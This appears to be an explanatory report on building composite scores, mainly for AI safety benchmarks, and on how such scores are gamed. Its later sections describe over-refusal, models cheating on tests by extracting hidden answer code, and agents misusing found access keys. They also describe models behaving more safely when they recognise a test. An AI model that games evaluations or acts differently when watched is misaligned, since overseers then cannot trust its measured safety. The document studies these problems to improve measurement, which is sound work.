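Staff also considered changing the method, either by including figures for Hong Kong and Taiwan in China's score or by using only the better of the two mainland cities that the report covered. Either change would have raised the score without falsifying any figures, so the builders of a composite should commit to a method before seeing the results.

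The 2020 edition also contained irregularities. A review by the Bank found that Azerbaijan should have ranked 28th instead of 34th, so alterations could also lower a country's rank. Saudi Arabia should have ranked 63rd instead of 62nd, and the United Arab Emirates stayed 16th after its data were corrected.

The manipulation came to light because staff reported problems internally in June 2020. The Bank paused the report, commissioned reviews, and then discontinued it in September 2021. Averaging ten topics reduced the effect of each altered figure but gave little protection against people who could edit any figure. An outsider would have had to influence lawyers, accountants or officials who supplied information on different topics. But an insider could alter whichever figures were easiest to defend, so the number of topics hardly affected how difficult manipulation was.

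### Comparing composites with single metrics

Testing whether composites resist gaming better than single metrics would require similar organisations facing the same rewards, some judged by a composite and others by one of its components. None of these cases provides that comparison. If Medicare had published only inspection ratings, owners couldn't have gained stars by misreporting staffing, but they would have had more reason to prepare for inspections or put pressure on inspectors. Journals are hard to compare this way because databases publish several metrics for each one, and an editor who tries to raise the impact factor usually changes the others too.

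The known cases are also a biased sample. Each came to light because somebody had other information, such as payroll records, the text of the papers or an insider's account. Manipulation that left no such evidence is missing from the sample, so the damage may be greater than it appears. But nobody can count the attempts that a good composite has prevented, such as when an editor considers gaming it and decides that it would take too much effort.

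## Combining AI safety benchmarks into one score

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring how safely an AI model responds. In a typical benchmark, researchers send the model a few hundred harmful requests, such as one for a phishing email, and a second AI model judges whether each reply is safe. The score is the share of safe replies. Other benchmarks test whether a model lies under pressure, relies on stereotypes or refuses harmless questions. Each benchmark is an indicator of the model's safety, which is the construct.

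### Three published composites

| Composite | Indicators | Scale | Combining rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Five benchmarks | 0 to 1 | Plain mean |
| AILuminate | Prompts in 12 hazard categories | Five grades, from Poor to Excellent | One grade for ordinary use, with a separate test of jailbreaks |
| EuroSafeAI | Three published scores | 0 to 100, then a letter | Plain mean |

HELM Safety comes from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. At its launch in 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, tested 24 models on six categories of risk: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. The five benchmarks are:

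- BBQ, multiple-choice questions that tempt the model to rely on a stereotype
- SimpleSafetyTests, 100 blunt requests for obviously harmful help
- HarmBench, harmful requests on subjects such as chemical weapons and misinformation
- AnthropicRedTeam, prompts from people who were trying to make a model misbehave
- XSTest, harmless requests that sound dangerous, mixed with harmful ones

Of the five indicators, only BBQ has an answer key. For the other four, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B judge every reply, and the benchmark averages their scores. Any bias the judges share, such as leniency towards polite replies, therefore introduces a shared error into all four. Kaiyom and colleagues say that a high score cannot establish that a model is safe.

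HELM Safety has since grown, and Stanford's AIMS lab has analysed its results for 81 models. The lab lists *HarmBench*, *XSTest*, *SimpleSafetyTests* and *Anthropic Red Team* as saturated, meaning that too many models score near the top for the test to separate them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise found that most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 overall. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, a secondary source, the HELM project entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. The existing leaderboards remain public, but Stanford plans no new official evaluations.

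MLCommons, the industry consortium behind AILuminate, keeps the prompts for its official grades confidential so that developers can't train on them. A system's grade depends on how its share of unsafe replies compares with a reference system's. A second MLCommons test uses prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Stanford HAI reports that nearly every system did worse on an early version of that test, some by a full grade or more. Reporting the two results separately is sensible, because in an average, good behaviour with ordinary users would offset weak defences against people trying to get round the safeguards.

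EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) ranks 17 models using data it describes as preliminary. It names four criteria: human rights, democracy, historical accuracy and avoiding socially harmful actions. But each overall score is the mean of only three published figures. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, has 74, 100 and 68, which average 81 and earn it an A, while Claude Opus 4.6 gets a B for 79. The three figures have equal weights, but their standard deviations across the 17 models are 7.3, 8.5 and 2.4 points, so the figure that varies least hardly affects the ranking.

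### An index of companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses a different construct, namely how responsibly a company develops and deploys AI. The July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, including governance, risk assessment and current harms. Only four of the 37 are benchmarks of model behaviour: HELM Safety, AIR-Bench, TrustLLM and a dashboard from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS).

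Seven experts read the evidence and grade companies in the domains they know about, weighting each indicator as they see fit. The Institute converts the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domains. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. A high grade in one domain can fully compensate for a low grade in another, so Anthropic's B+ for sharing information helped offset its D+ for existential safety.

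A company can score very differently on the two constructs. Alibaba Cloud's Qwen model had the highest HELM Safety score of the eight the Institute lists, at 0.98, but the company received a D−. It has no published safety framework, and a high score for its model's behavior doesn't make up for that.

Expert graders can consider evidence that no formula would handle well, such as how a company responded to an accident. But outsiders can't test the ranking by changing the weights, because the reviewers' individual grades are confidential and the weights were never fixed.

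### What the benchmarks cover

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks that appeared between 2018 and 2026. Of these, 165 are only in English, and 137 have code repositories that the catalogue classes as stale. Solanke recorded what each benchmark tests and how it defines its metrics, and found that the same metric name often refers to different measurements. A "safety score" can mean that a model leaked no forbidden information, that it suited its answers to a particular user, or that it followed medical ethics. Scores with different names can also rest on much the same evidence. NESSiE, a benchmark of whether models release information only to the right people, reports separate scores for safety, helpfulness and both together, all from the same pairs of test cases. Averaging all three would count much the same evidence three times.

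Solanke makes a good case that such clashes are common but concedes that a full count would strengthen it. The composites in the catalogue also vary. Some weight every test equally, some give certain domains more weight, and others base the score on whether the model cheated.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and sorts them by the kind of risk they address. Of these, 170 (81 per cent) test for known risks with fixed triggers, such as a standard list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers already understand in outline, and only two look for wholly unforeseen behaviour. Most of the benchmarks (79 per cent) rely mainly or solely on pass rates, which count a rude remark and instructions for a weapon as equal failures. Just 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity, and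 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

These gaps limit what any composite can measure. Averaging fifty tests of known risks measures those risks more precisely, but it does not cover unknown ones. In addition, 68 per cent of the benchmarks test single exchanges, which are unlike a long conversation or an agent working for hours.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compares benchmark questions with the Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act. The code lists 13 capabilities that could make a model dangerous and nine propensities, such as discriminatory bias.

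1. They gathered 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks.
2. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities each one tests.
3. Three AI models labelled the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the experts, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled all 194,955 questions.

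On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions tested for a tendency to hallucinate, and 31.2 per cent tested for unreliable performance. A question could have several labels. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. Of the 844 questions counted as relevant to loss of control, 813 were labelled "misalignment", and most of those came from philosophy exams.

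The headline figures need care because MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, supplies 59 per cent of the questions, and the labelling counts a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. The corpus includes BBQ but none of the other four HELM Safety benchmarks. The study is therefore strong evidence that popular general benchmarks neglect loss of control, but weak evidence about specialised safety benchmarks. The counts for rare categories are also uncertain. Gemini found 17 questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a sample of 597 would be expected to contain none of them, so the experts could hardly check Gemini's accuracy in that category.

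### How closely safety benchmarks agree

Two benchmarks can cover the same hazard and still rank models differently. Checking whether they do requires correlations between their scores, and researchers have published few of these. Solanke's catalogue reports none. Readers can calculate some from the Future of Life Institute's figures, which give four benchmark averages for the same eight companies' models. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. TrustLLM covers six areas, including truthfulness, privacy and fairness. The CAIS dashboard combines six tests, including MASK, which measures how readily a model lies under pressure.

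| Rank correlation | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| AIR-Bench | | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| TrustLLM | | | 0.74 |

The average correlation is 0.67, somewhat lower than the correlations of 0.8 and above between the impact factor, SNIP and SJR. But each correlation is very uncertain because it is based on only eight models. The 95 per cent interval for the correlation of 0.47 is roughly −0.4 to 0.9.

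GLM 5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, accounts for much of the disagreement between HELM Safety and AIR-Bench. Without it, the correlation between the two benchmarks rises to 0.83. GLM 5.1 came first on AIR-Bench and sixth on HELM Safety, probably because AIR-Bench rewards refusals and contains no harmless prompts, while XSTest, one of HELM Safety's five parts, penalises models for refusing harmless prompts. GLM 5.1 scored 0.94 on AIR-Bench and 0.46 on XSTest, which is consistent with refusing too much.

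Whether two benchmarks look redundant can depend on which models are sampled. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed both HELM Safety and AIR-Bench scores for six models. The two benchmarks ranked the models in the same order, apart from one tie on HELM Safety. Dropping one benchmark as redundant that month would have meant losing the evidence about GLM 5.1 six months later.

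Small changes to a test can also reorder models. Kaiyom and colleagues gave nine models the HarmBench requests with and without text designed to defeat their safeguards. Scores were 25.9 per cent lower on average with the added text, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.77. Claude 3 Haiku dropped from second to fourth and GPT-4 Turbo from third to sixth.

### Building a composite from published scores

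The published scores are enough to build a small composite, but "safety" is too broad a construct for it. Bias, dishonesty and helping to make weapons are separate problems, and a model could have any one of them alone. They are formative indicators of safety, while two benchmarks of harmful requests are closer to reflective indicators of one disposition. A composite for a company choosing a general assistant could instead measure whether the model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones and doesn't lie.

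All the scores must then run in the same direction, so that higher means better on every benchmark or worse on every benchmark. A measure's name doesn't reliably show its direction, since a high refusal rate is good on a benchmark of harmful requests and bad on one of harmless requests. The direction is unclear for one component of the CAIS dashboard, a virology test. The dashboard's average is marked as better when lower, but the Future of Life Institute describes the virology score as the rate at which models refuse hazardous questions, which should be better when higher. The virology figures are probably rates of answering, because models with freely downloadable weights and few safeguards score close to 100. If they are refusal rates, reversing them would move Grok 4.3 from third to seventh and Claude Opus 4.7 from first to third.

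The next step is to group the benchmarks. HarmBench and AIR-Bench both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, so they form one group and share its weight. They also share a judge, since Yu and colleagues report that AIR-Bench uses GPT-4o too. XSTest and MASK each form their own group.

Standardising is less routine for safety benchmarks than for journals. Most benchmark scores are already percentages, so they can be averaged as they are, which is what HELM Safety does. But its five parts differ greatly in spread. In the May 2026 figures, the standard deviation across models was 0.31 on BBQ, leaving out one suspect score, and 0.04 on AnthropicRedTeam, so BBQ has about eight times as much effect on the differences between models in a plain mean. Z-scores would remove this imbalance, but they would also make tiny differences on a saturated test count as much as large differences elsewhere.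 On SimpleSafetyTests, one standard deviation is about six answers out of 100, and a gap of that size would count as much as a gap of 0.31 on BBQ. Leaving saturated tests out of the average and treating them as a minimum that every model should pass avoids both problems.

The table shows the result with z-scores, MASK reversed and equal weights for the three groups.

| Model | Refusing harmful requests | Answering harmless ones (XSTest) | Not lying (MASK) | Mean | Lowest |
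|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.24 | 0.38 | −0.24 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.18 | 0.63 | −0.80 | 0.00 | −0.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.48 | 0.26 | 0.10 | −0.04 | −0.48 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.38 | −2.43 | 1.06 | −0.33 | −2.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | −0.66 | −1.12 | −0.57 | −1.12 |
| Mistral Large | −2.29 | 0.50 | −1.40 | −1.06 | −2.29 |

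GPT-5.5 stays first whichever group the builder leaves out. GLM 5.1 comes third without XSTest and last without MASK, so a single rank for it would be of little use. Mistral Large has an above-average XSTest score and the worst scores on both tests of harmful requests, and taking the mean lets its XSTest score offset the other two. Whether that is acceptable depends on the user. Someone running a public service might compare models by their lowest score instead of the mean, or set a minimum for each group and compare only the models that pass.

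The table lacks intervals, and so do most published benchmark scores. Yu and colleagues found that 94 per cent of benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty, but typically with a disclaimer. The arithmetic for chance in the choice of prompts is simple. A score of p on n prompts has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

so Claude Opus 4.7's 0.94 on HarmBench, which has 400 prompts, has a 95 per cent interval of about 0.92 to 0.96. The formula fails for perfect scores. A model that gives 100 safe replies to 100 prompts could still give unsafe replies to up to 3 per cent of such prompts. For the composite, the builder can resample the prompts in every benchmark, as Gordienko and colleagues did with exam questions, and report the range that covers 95 per cent of the results. It is best to redraw similar prompts together, because ten versions of one question are not ten independent pieces of evidence.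 The resulting interval still leaves out mistakes by the judge and hazards that none of the benchmarks test.

### Missing scores

The composite above leaves out BBQ and the CAIS test of AI agents, partly because each lacks a usable score for one model. Such gaps are common because developers choose which benchmarks to report and independent testers can't afford to run every test. For example, none of the four benchmark averages was available for Meta's current model.

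Averaging whatever scores are available for each model can reverse the order of two models. Suppose model X scores 95 on benchmark 1 and 80 on benchmark 2, and model Y scores 90 on benchmark 2 and 60 on benchmark 3. X has the higher average, 87.5 to 75, even though Y scored higher on the only benchmark they share.

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Mean of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
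| X | 95 | 80 | – | 87.5 |
| Y | – | 90 | 60 | 75 |

Model X has a higher mean score than model Y, although Y scored higher on the only benchmark they share. Y's mean is probably lower because Y was tested on benchmark 3, which is hard, while X was tested on benchmark 1, which is easy.

Qwen3.6 Max, for example, has no score on the CAIS dashboard's test of AI agents, where most models do badly. Its published average of 56.32 therefore covers five tests, while the other models' averages cover six. That average puts it fifth of eight, but it comes seventh on the five tests that all eight models took. If Qwen were as far from the average on the agent test as it is on the other five, it would score roughly 80 there, and its overall average would worsen to 60.2, level with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

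Missing scores can also look like real ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a BBQ score of 0.00, although random guessing among the three options would get about a third right. HELM Safety requires an exact match with the answer key, so the model probably answered in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise. Gemini's published average, 0.87, is the mean of its scores on the other four tests. With the zero included, the average would be 0.70, and Gemini would fall from joint fourth to seventh. Leaving out the zero is reasonable, but then BBQ should be left out of the other models' averages too, which would put Gemini sixth.

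Comparing models only on shared tests is fair but wasteful, and with many models there may be no test that all of them took. A latent-trait model uses every score. The research organisation Epoch AI uses one for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks of general ability. The model assumes that each AI system has one underlying level θ and each benchmark has a difficulty d, and predicts

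score = σ(a(θ − d))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The slope a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. When θ equals d, the predicted score is 50 per cent. A computer adjusts all the levels, difficulties and slopes together until the predictions fit the observed scores as closely as possible. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so the builder has to fix them.

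If every slope is 1, you can solve the example by hand using odds, the share of successes divided by the share of failures.

1. On benchmark 2, Y's odds are 90/10 = 9 and X's are 80/20 = 4. Y's odds are 2.25 times as high.
2. With equal slopes, the model assumes that this ratio holds on every benchmark.
3. On benchmark 1, X's odds are 95/5 = 19, so Y's would be 19 × 2.25 = 42.75, a score of 97.7.
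4. On benchmark 3, Y's odds are 60/40 = 1.5, so X's would be 1.5/2.25 = 0.67, a score of 40.

With the gaps filled in, X averages 71.7 and Y averages 82.6, so Y is ahead. Benchmark 2 links the other two, which have no direct overlap.

The comparison between X and Y depends entirely on that link. If benchmark 2 has only 100 prompts, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between them just includes zero. More shared tests would strengthen the link, as would data from other systems that took two or more of the benchmarks. A latent-trait model also assumes that whether a score is missing is unrelated to how well the system would have done. If developers tend to leave out results that are unusually bad for a model's general level, the estimates will be too high.

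A more serious difficulty is that the model has only one θ for each system. Stanford AIMS fitted the equal-slope version, called a Rasch model, to HarmBench, treating each of the 400 prompts as a separate test. It used 80 per cent of the 32,400 replies from 81 models to predict the rest. Given one safe and one unsafe reply from the remaining replies, the fitted model gave the safe one a higher predicted chance of being safe 92 per cent of the time. One level per model therefore works well within a single benchmark. (One of the 81 models gave the same result on every prompt, so its level had no finite estimate.)

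A single level θ for each model may work badly across benchmarks of different hazards. GLM 5.1 scored 0.94 on AIR-Bench and 0.46 on XSTest, while Mistral Large scored 0.40 and 0.94. If both slopes are positive, the model with the higher θ must have the higher predicted score on both tests, so no pair of levels can fit these results. Among the eight models, HarmBench and XSTest correlate at only 0.09. Estimating a separate level for each group of hazards is safer, even if that leaves some gaps unfilled.

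### Safety scores that follow general capability

A latent trait, like a first principal component, reflects what the benchmarks have most in common, which for safety benchmarks may be general capability. A more capable model knows more facts, follows instructions better and makes fewer careless mistakes, all of which can raise its safety score even if its developer has done nothing to make it safer. In 2024, Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress in safety. They test safety benchmarks by calculating a general capability score for many models from ordinary benchmarks and correlating each safety benchmark with it. Prandi and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that capability and scale often explain high scores on safety benchmarks.

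Averaging makes this problem worse. Suppose k standardised safety benchmarks each correlate with capability at c and otherwise have nothing in common. Any two of them then correlate at c², and their average correlates with capability at

c / √([1 + (k − 1)c²] / k)

If each benchmark correlates with capability at 0.6, capability accounts for 36 per cent of the variance in each. An average of five benchmarks correlates with capability at 0.86, and an average of ten at 0.92. Averaging tends to cancel out whatever is specific to one benchmark, including any real evidence about one kind of safety, while capability remains. Someone who checked each benchmark separately might find none of these correlations alarming and still build a composite that mostly measures capability.

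CAIS chose the tests on its dashboard partly to avoid this. The Future of Life Institute says they measure traits that don't automatically improve with a model's size or training, and that they correlate weakly with general capability. That description is doubtful for one of the six, which measures how far a model's stated confidence differs from its accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. A model that always states 90 per cent confidence has an error of 80 points if it gets 10 per cent of the answers right, and 50 points if it gets 40 per cent right. The error falls because the model answers more questions correctly, even though it is no better at signalling uncertainty.

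Newer results are mixed. Between November 2025 and May 2026, five companies replaced the models listed for them on HELM Safety with newer ones, and all five scored higher on HarmBench. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.47 to 0.68 and xAI's from 0.40 to 0.91. These gains could reflect greater capability or better safety training, and a comparison over time can't separate the two. The overall HELM Safety score fell for four of the five companies, so it can't simply be tracking capability. But some of the fall probably comes from faulty scoring. DeepSeek's BBQ score dropped from 0.97 to 0.49, and a newer model is unlikely to be that much worse at multiple-choice questions.

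Comparing large and small models from the same developer helps show whether capability affects a composite safety score, because the models probably have similar safety training. In EuroSafeAI's ranking, GPT-5.4 scores 75 and GPT-5.4 Mini 74, while DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 71 and the larger V4 Pro 70. Capability seems to have little effect on that composite, at least within a family, though the evidence is only two pairs of models.

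If a safety benchmark correlates strongly with capability, the builder of a composite score can drop it or adjust for capability by subtracting the score that each model's capability predicts. Suppose the correlation is 0.8. A model two standard deviations above average in capability should then score 1.6 standard deviations above average on the benchmark. If it scores 1.2 above, it looks safe in the raw ranking but does worse than its capability predicts. Adjusted scores are noisier. In this example, only 36 per cent of the variance remains after the adjustment, so random error that made up 10 per cent of the original variance makes up 28 per cent of what is left.

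Adjusting safety scores for capability isn't always right. The raw score suits a hospital that wants a model that gives few dangerous answers, because it makes no difference to patients whether the model is careful or merely knowledgeable. The adjusted score is better for a regulator that wants to know whether a developer's safety work is keeping pace with its models. For some hazards, greater capability makes a model more dangerous. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 might help someone design a weapon, while GPT-2 would be useless for this. A benchmark that gives higher scores to models with less of this knowledge will correlate negatively with capability. Averaging it with benchmarks that correlate positively could produce a composite unrelated to capability, but only because a weaker model's ignorance offsets its poor behaviour.

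Publishing each benchmark's correlation with capability alongside the composite score would at least let readers see how much of the score might reflect capability. Neither HELM Safety's launch report nor EuroSafeAI's ranking includes these correlations.

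## How a combined AI safety score can be gamed, and how to limit it

Suppose a builder combines four benchmarks into one safety score. Three test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the fourth tests whether it answers harmless ones. All scores are percentages, and higher is better. Models P, Q and R are ordinary assistants, while S refuses every request, even harmless ones.

| Model | Refusal test 1 | Refusal test 2 | Refusal test 3 | Harmless requests | Mean z-score | Mean z-score, refusal tests grouped | Geometric mean of raw scores |
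|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 93 | 80 | 95 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 90.5 |
| Q | 90 | 90 | 70 | 97 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 86.1 |
| R | 80 | 78 | 55 | 98 | −0.94 | −0.42 | 76.2 |
| S | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.53 | −0.22 | 0 |

S comes first on the mean z-score. The three refusal tests together have 75 per cent of the weight, but they correlate with each other at about 0.97 or more, so they are nearly one measurement. If the score included only two of them, P would come first, whichever two were used. The third test adds almost no information, but it changes the winner because it counts the same behaviour again.

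Standardising also helps S. On a list of four, no z-score can be more than √3 (about 1.73) from zero, so S loses only 1.73 points on the harmless-request test despite failing it completely. Averaging the raw percentages would put S last with 75.0, though not far behind R's 77.8.

Averaging the three refusal tests first, and then averaging the result with the score on harmless requests, drops S to third. It still beats R, which most people would much rather use. The geometric mean puts S last, with a score of zero. Principal-component weights would make matters worse, because the test of harmless requests correlates negatively with all three refusal tests. The first component would give it a negative weight and so penalise models for being helpful.

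HELM Safety also has more tests of refusal than of helpfulness, but it averages raw scores. A model that refused everything would get full marks on three of its five benchmarks and presumably zero on the multiple-choice one. Its overall score would be between 0.6 and 0.8, below the 0.9 or more that most recent models get. A milder tendency to refuse too much, however, might lower a model's score only slightly.

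### Refusing too much

A developer can raise scores on every benchmark that rewards refusals by training the model to refuse more often. This also lowers scores on benchmarks that test whether the model answers harmless requests. How much the developer gains depends on whether the extra refusals are of harmful requests.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models with freely downloadable weights. The table shows results for four of them on OR-Bench, a benchmark made up largely of harmless requests that sound risky.

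| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refused two-fifths of the harmless requests but still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, though with so few models the 95 per cent interval is wide, from about −0.46 to 0.41.

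In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) found the opposite, a strong link between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The difference may come from the prompts. Several of the models Al Hasan and Biswas tested almost never gave an unsafe answer, so refusing more could hardly improve their scores. Deniz and colleagues wrote new harmful prompts and selected those that separated models well, which leaves more room for refusals to raise a model's score. If this explanation is right, the incentive for blanket refusal is strongest on difficult benchmarks, which builders prefer once the easy ones are saturated.

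### Training on test material

Many benchmarks publish their prompts, so a developer can train a model on them, either deliberately or by accident when collecting web pages that contain them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model gains from training on material similar to the test, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Chatbot Arena measures general preference, not safety, but developers could train models for safety tests in the same way.

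They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of the training data that came from the Arena. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the same site, and on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

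The win rate more than doubled while the exam score fell slightly. Training on test material therefore tends to raise scores on one benchmark, or a few that draw on the same source, and has less effect on a composite. If Q's developer trained on the first refusal test until Q scored 100, Q's grouped score would rise from 0.20 to 0.35 and P's would fall to 0.39, so Q would still be second.

Teaching a model about testing in general can raise its safety scores more widely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on invented documents about how evaluations work then scored as safer on benchmarks, without mentioning in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Articles about AI testing are common on the web, so a developer could produce some of this effect by accident.

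Gaming can also happen without a person deciding to cheat. Solanke describes PostTrainBench, in which AI agents must improve other models through further training. Some agents trained on the test data, downloaded models that others had already tuned, or misused access keys they had found.

### Cheating during a test

A model that can run programs may find the answers during the test. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, encountered this when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to grade it.

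| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so it was not a neutral choice.

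The time horizon measures capability, so cheating makes the model look more capable, which a safety composite might count as more dangerous. On a benchmark that rewards safe behaviour, cheating would make the model look safer. Cheating changes scores only on tests that can be exploited, but a general willingness to exploit them could affect many tests of AI agents. A builder should decide in advance how to score cheating and report the cheating rate separately, since cheating is itself evidence about a model's safety. METR believes the rate also depends on how the instructions are worded, so it is a somewhat unstable indicator.

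### Choosing what to publish

A developer usually has several versions of a model before release and can publish the one that scored best. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. Only a few companies appeared to know that they could test privately and withhold the results.

To measure the benefit, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Within each pair, the scores' intervals overlap, so luck could explain much of both gaps, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits. The researchers acknowledge that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

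The same arithmetic applies to safety tests. Suppose 27 variants each have a 90 per cent chance of giving a safe reply to any prompt, and a test has 400 prompts. Each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, and the best of the 27 is on average about two standard errors above the true rate, or about 93 per cent. In an equally weighted composite of four such tests, picking the best variant on one test adds about 0.75 points to the composite. Picking the variant with the best composite adds about 1.5, because its scores tend to be slightly above the true rate on all four tests.

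A developer can also choose which benchmarks to report. If S's developer left out the benchmark of harmless requests and the builder averaged whatever was available, S would score 100. The omission would change none of the individual scores, but it would move the composite more than most tampering could. The builder can prevent this by requiring results on every benchmark before giving a model an overall score.

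### Behaving differently when a test is recognisable

Safety tests often look different from ordinary use. If a model recognises a test and behaves more carefully, its score rises without a matching improvement in how it treats real users. This counts as gaming even if nobody intended it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates three things that are easy to confuse: recognising a test, saying so and acting on it.

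The best-known evidence is Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), from a joint project with OpenAI. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to reason about rules against deception before acting. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions, such as lying or secretly sabotaging work, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

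But the models also remarked more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The share of responses with such a remark rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent for o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 per cent for o4-mini. Experiments that varied o3's reasoning showed that thinking about being tested reduced its covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models behaving better when they suspected a test, as OpenAI also warns. This probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, because more than nine-tenths of responses contained no such remark, unless the models often recognised tests without saying so.

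A separate OpenAI training run aimed only at improving capabilities raised the rate of such remarks from 2.0 to 20.6 per cent. A developer could therefore increase this source of error just by making a model better at reasoning.

*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports a later study by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, in which 3 to 6 per cent of responses mentioned a test. Those responses refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than the rest. Even at the top of both ranges, this would raise the overall refusal rate by only about one percentage point (0.06 × 18). At the 20.6 per cent that OpenAI observed, the increase would be nearly four points. The comparison may exaggerate the effect, because blatantly harmful prompts make a model more likely both to suspect a test and to refuse. It could also miss models that recognise a test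 without mentioning it.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, told 35 open models that a grader would assess their response to a harmful request from HarmBench. On average, the share of requests the models complied with fell from 18.0 to 13.2 per cent. Telling the models instead that the situation was real reduced it to 12.2 per cent, so they may have been responding to any sign that the answer mattered, and not to testing in particular. The effects varied widely, and one model's compliance fell by 44.3 percentage points under one of the two framings.

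Experiments on models' internal activity are harder to explain as a reaction to wording. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that when Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. A system-card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports a moderate increase in misbehaviour when Anthropic suppressed a similar signal in a later model. Random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects, so damage from interfering with the model doesn't fully explain the increase.

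This route can change scores on many benchmarks at once. During the last stage of Olmo's training, the rate of remarks about testing rose and fell at roughly the same times on all five safety benchmarks that researchers tracked. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that a simple classifier using the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B correctly labelled existing safety evaluations as tests. If all the benchmarks in a composite look like tests, they share the resulting error.

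Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, found that being tested changes some models' behavior more than others', and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that even the direction of the change varies. A uniform improvement would leave the ranking unchanged, but these differences could make a composite rank two models wrongly, with no sign of the error in the scores.

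### Matching defences to routes

A defence that works well against one route may do nothing about another.

| Route | Benchmarks it moves | Most useful defence |
|---|---|---|
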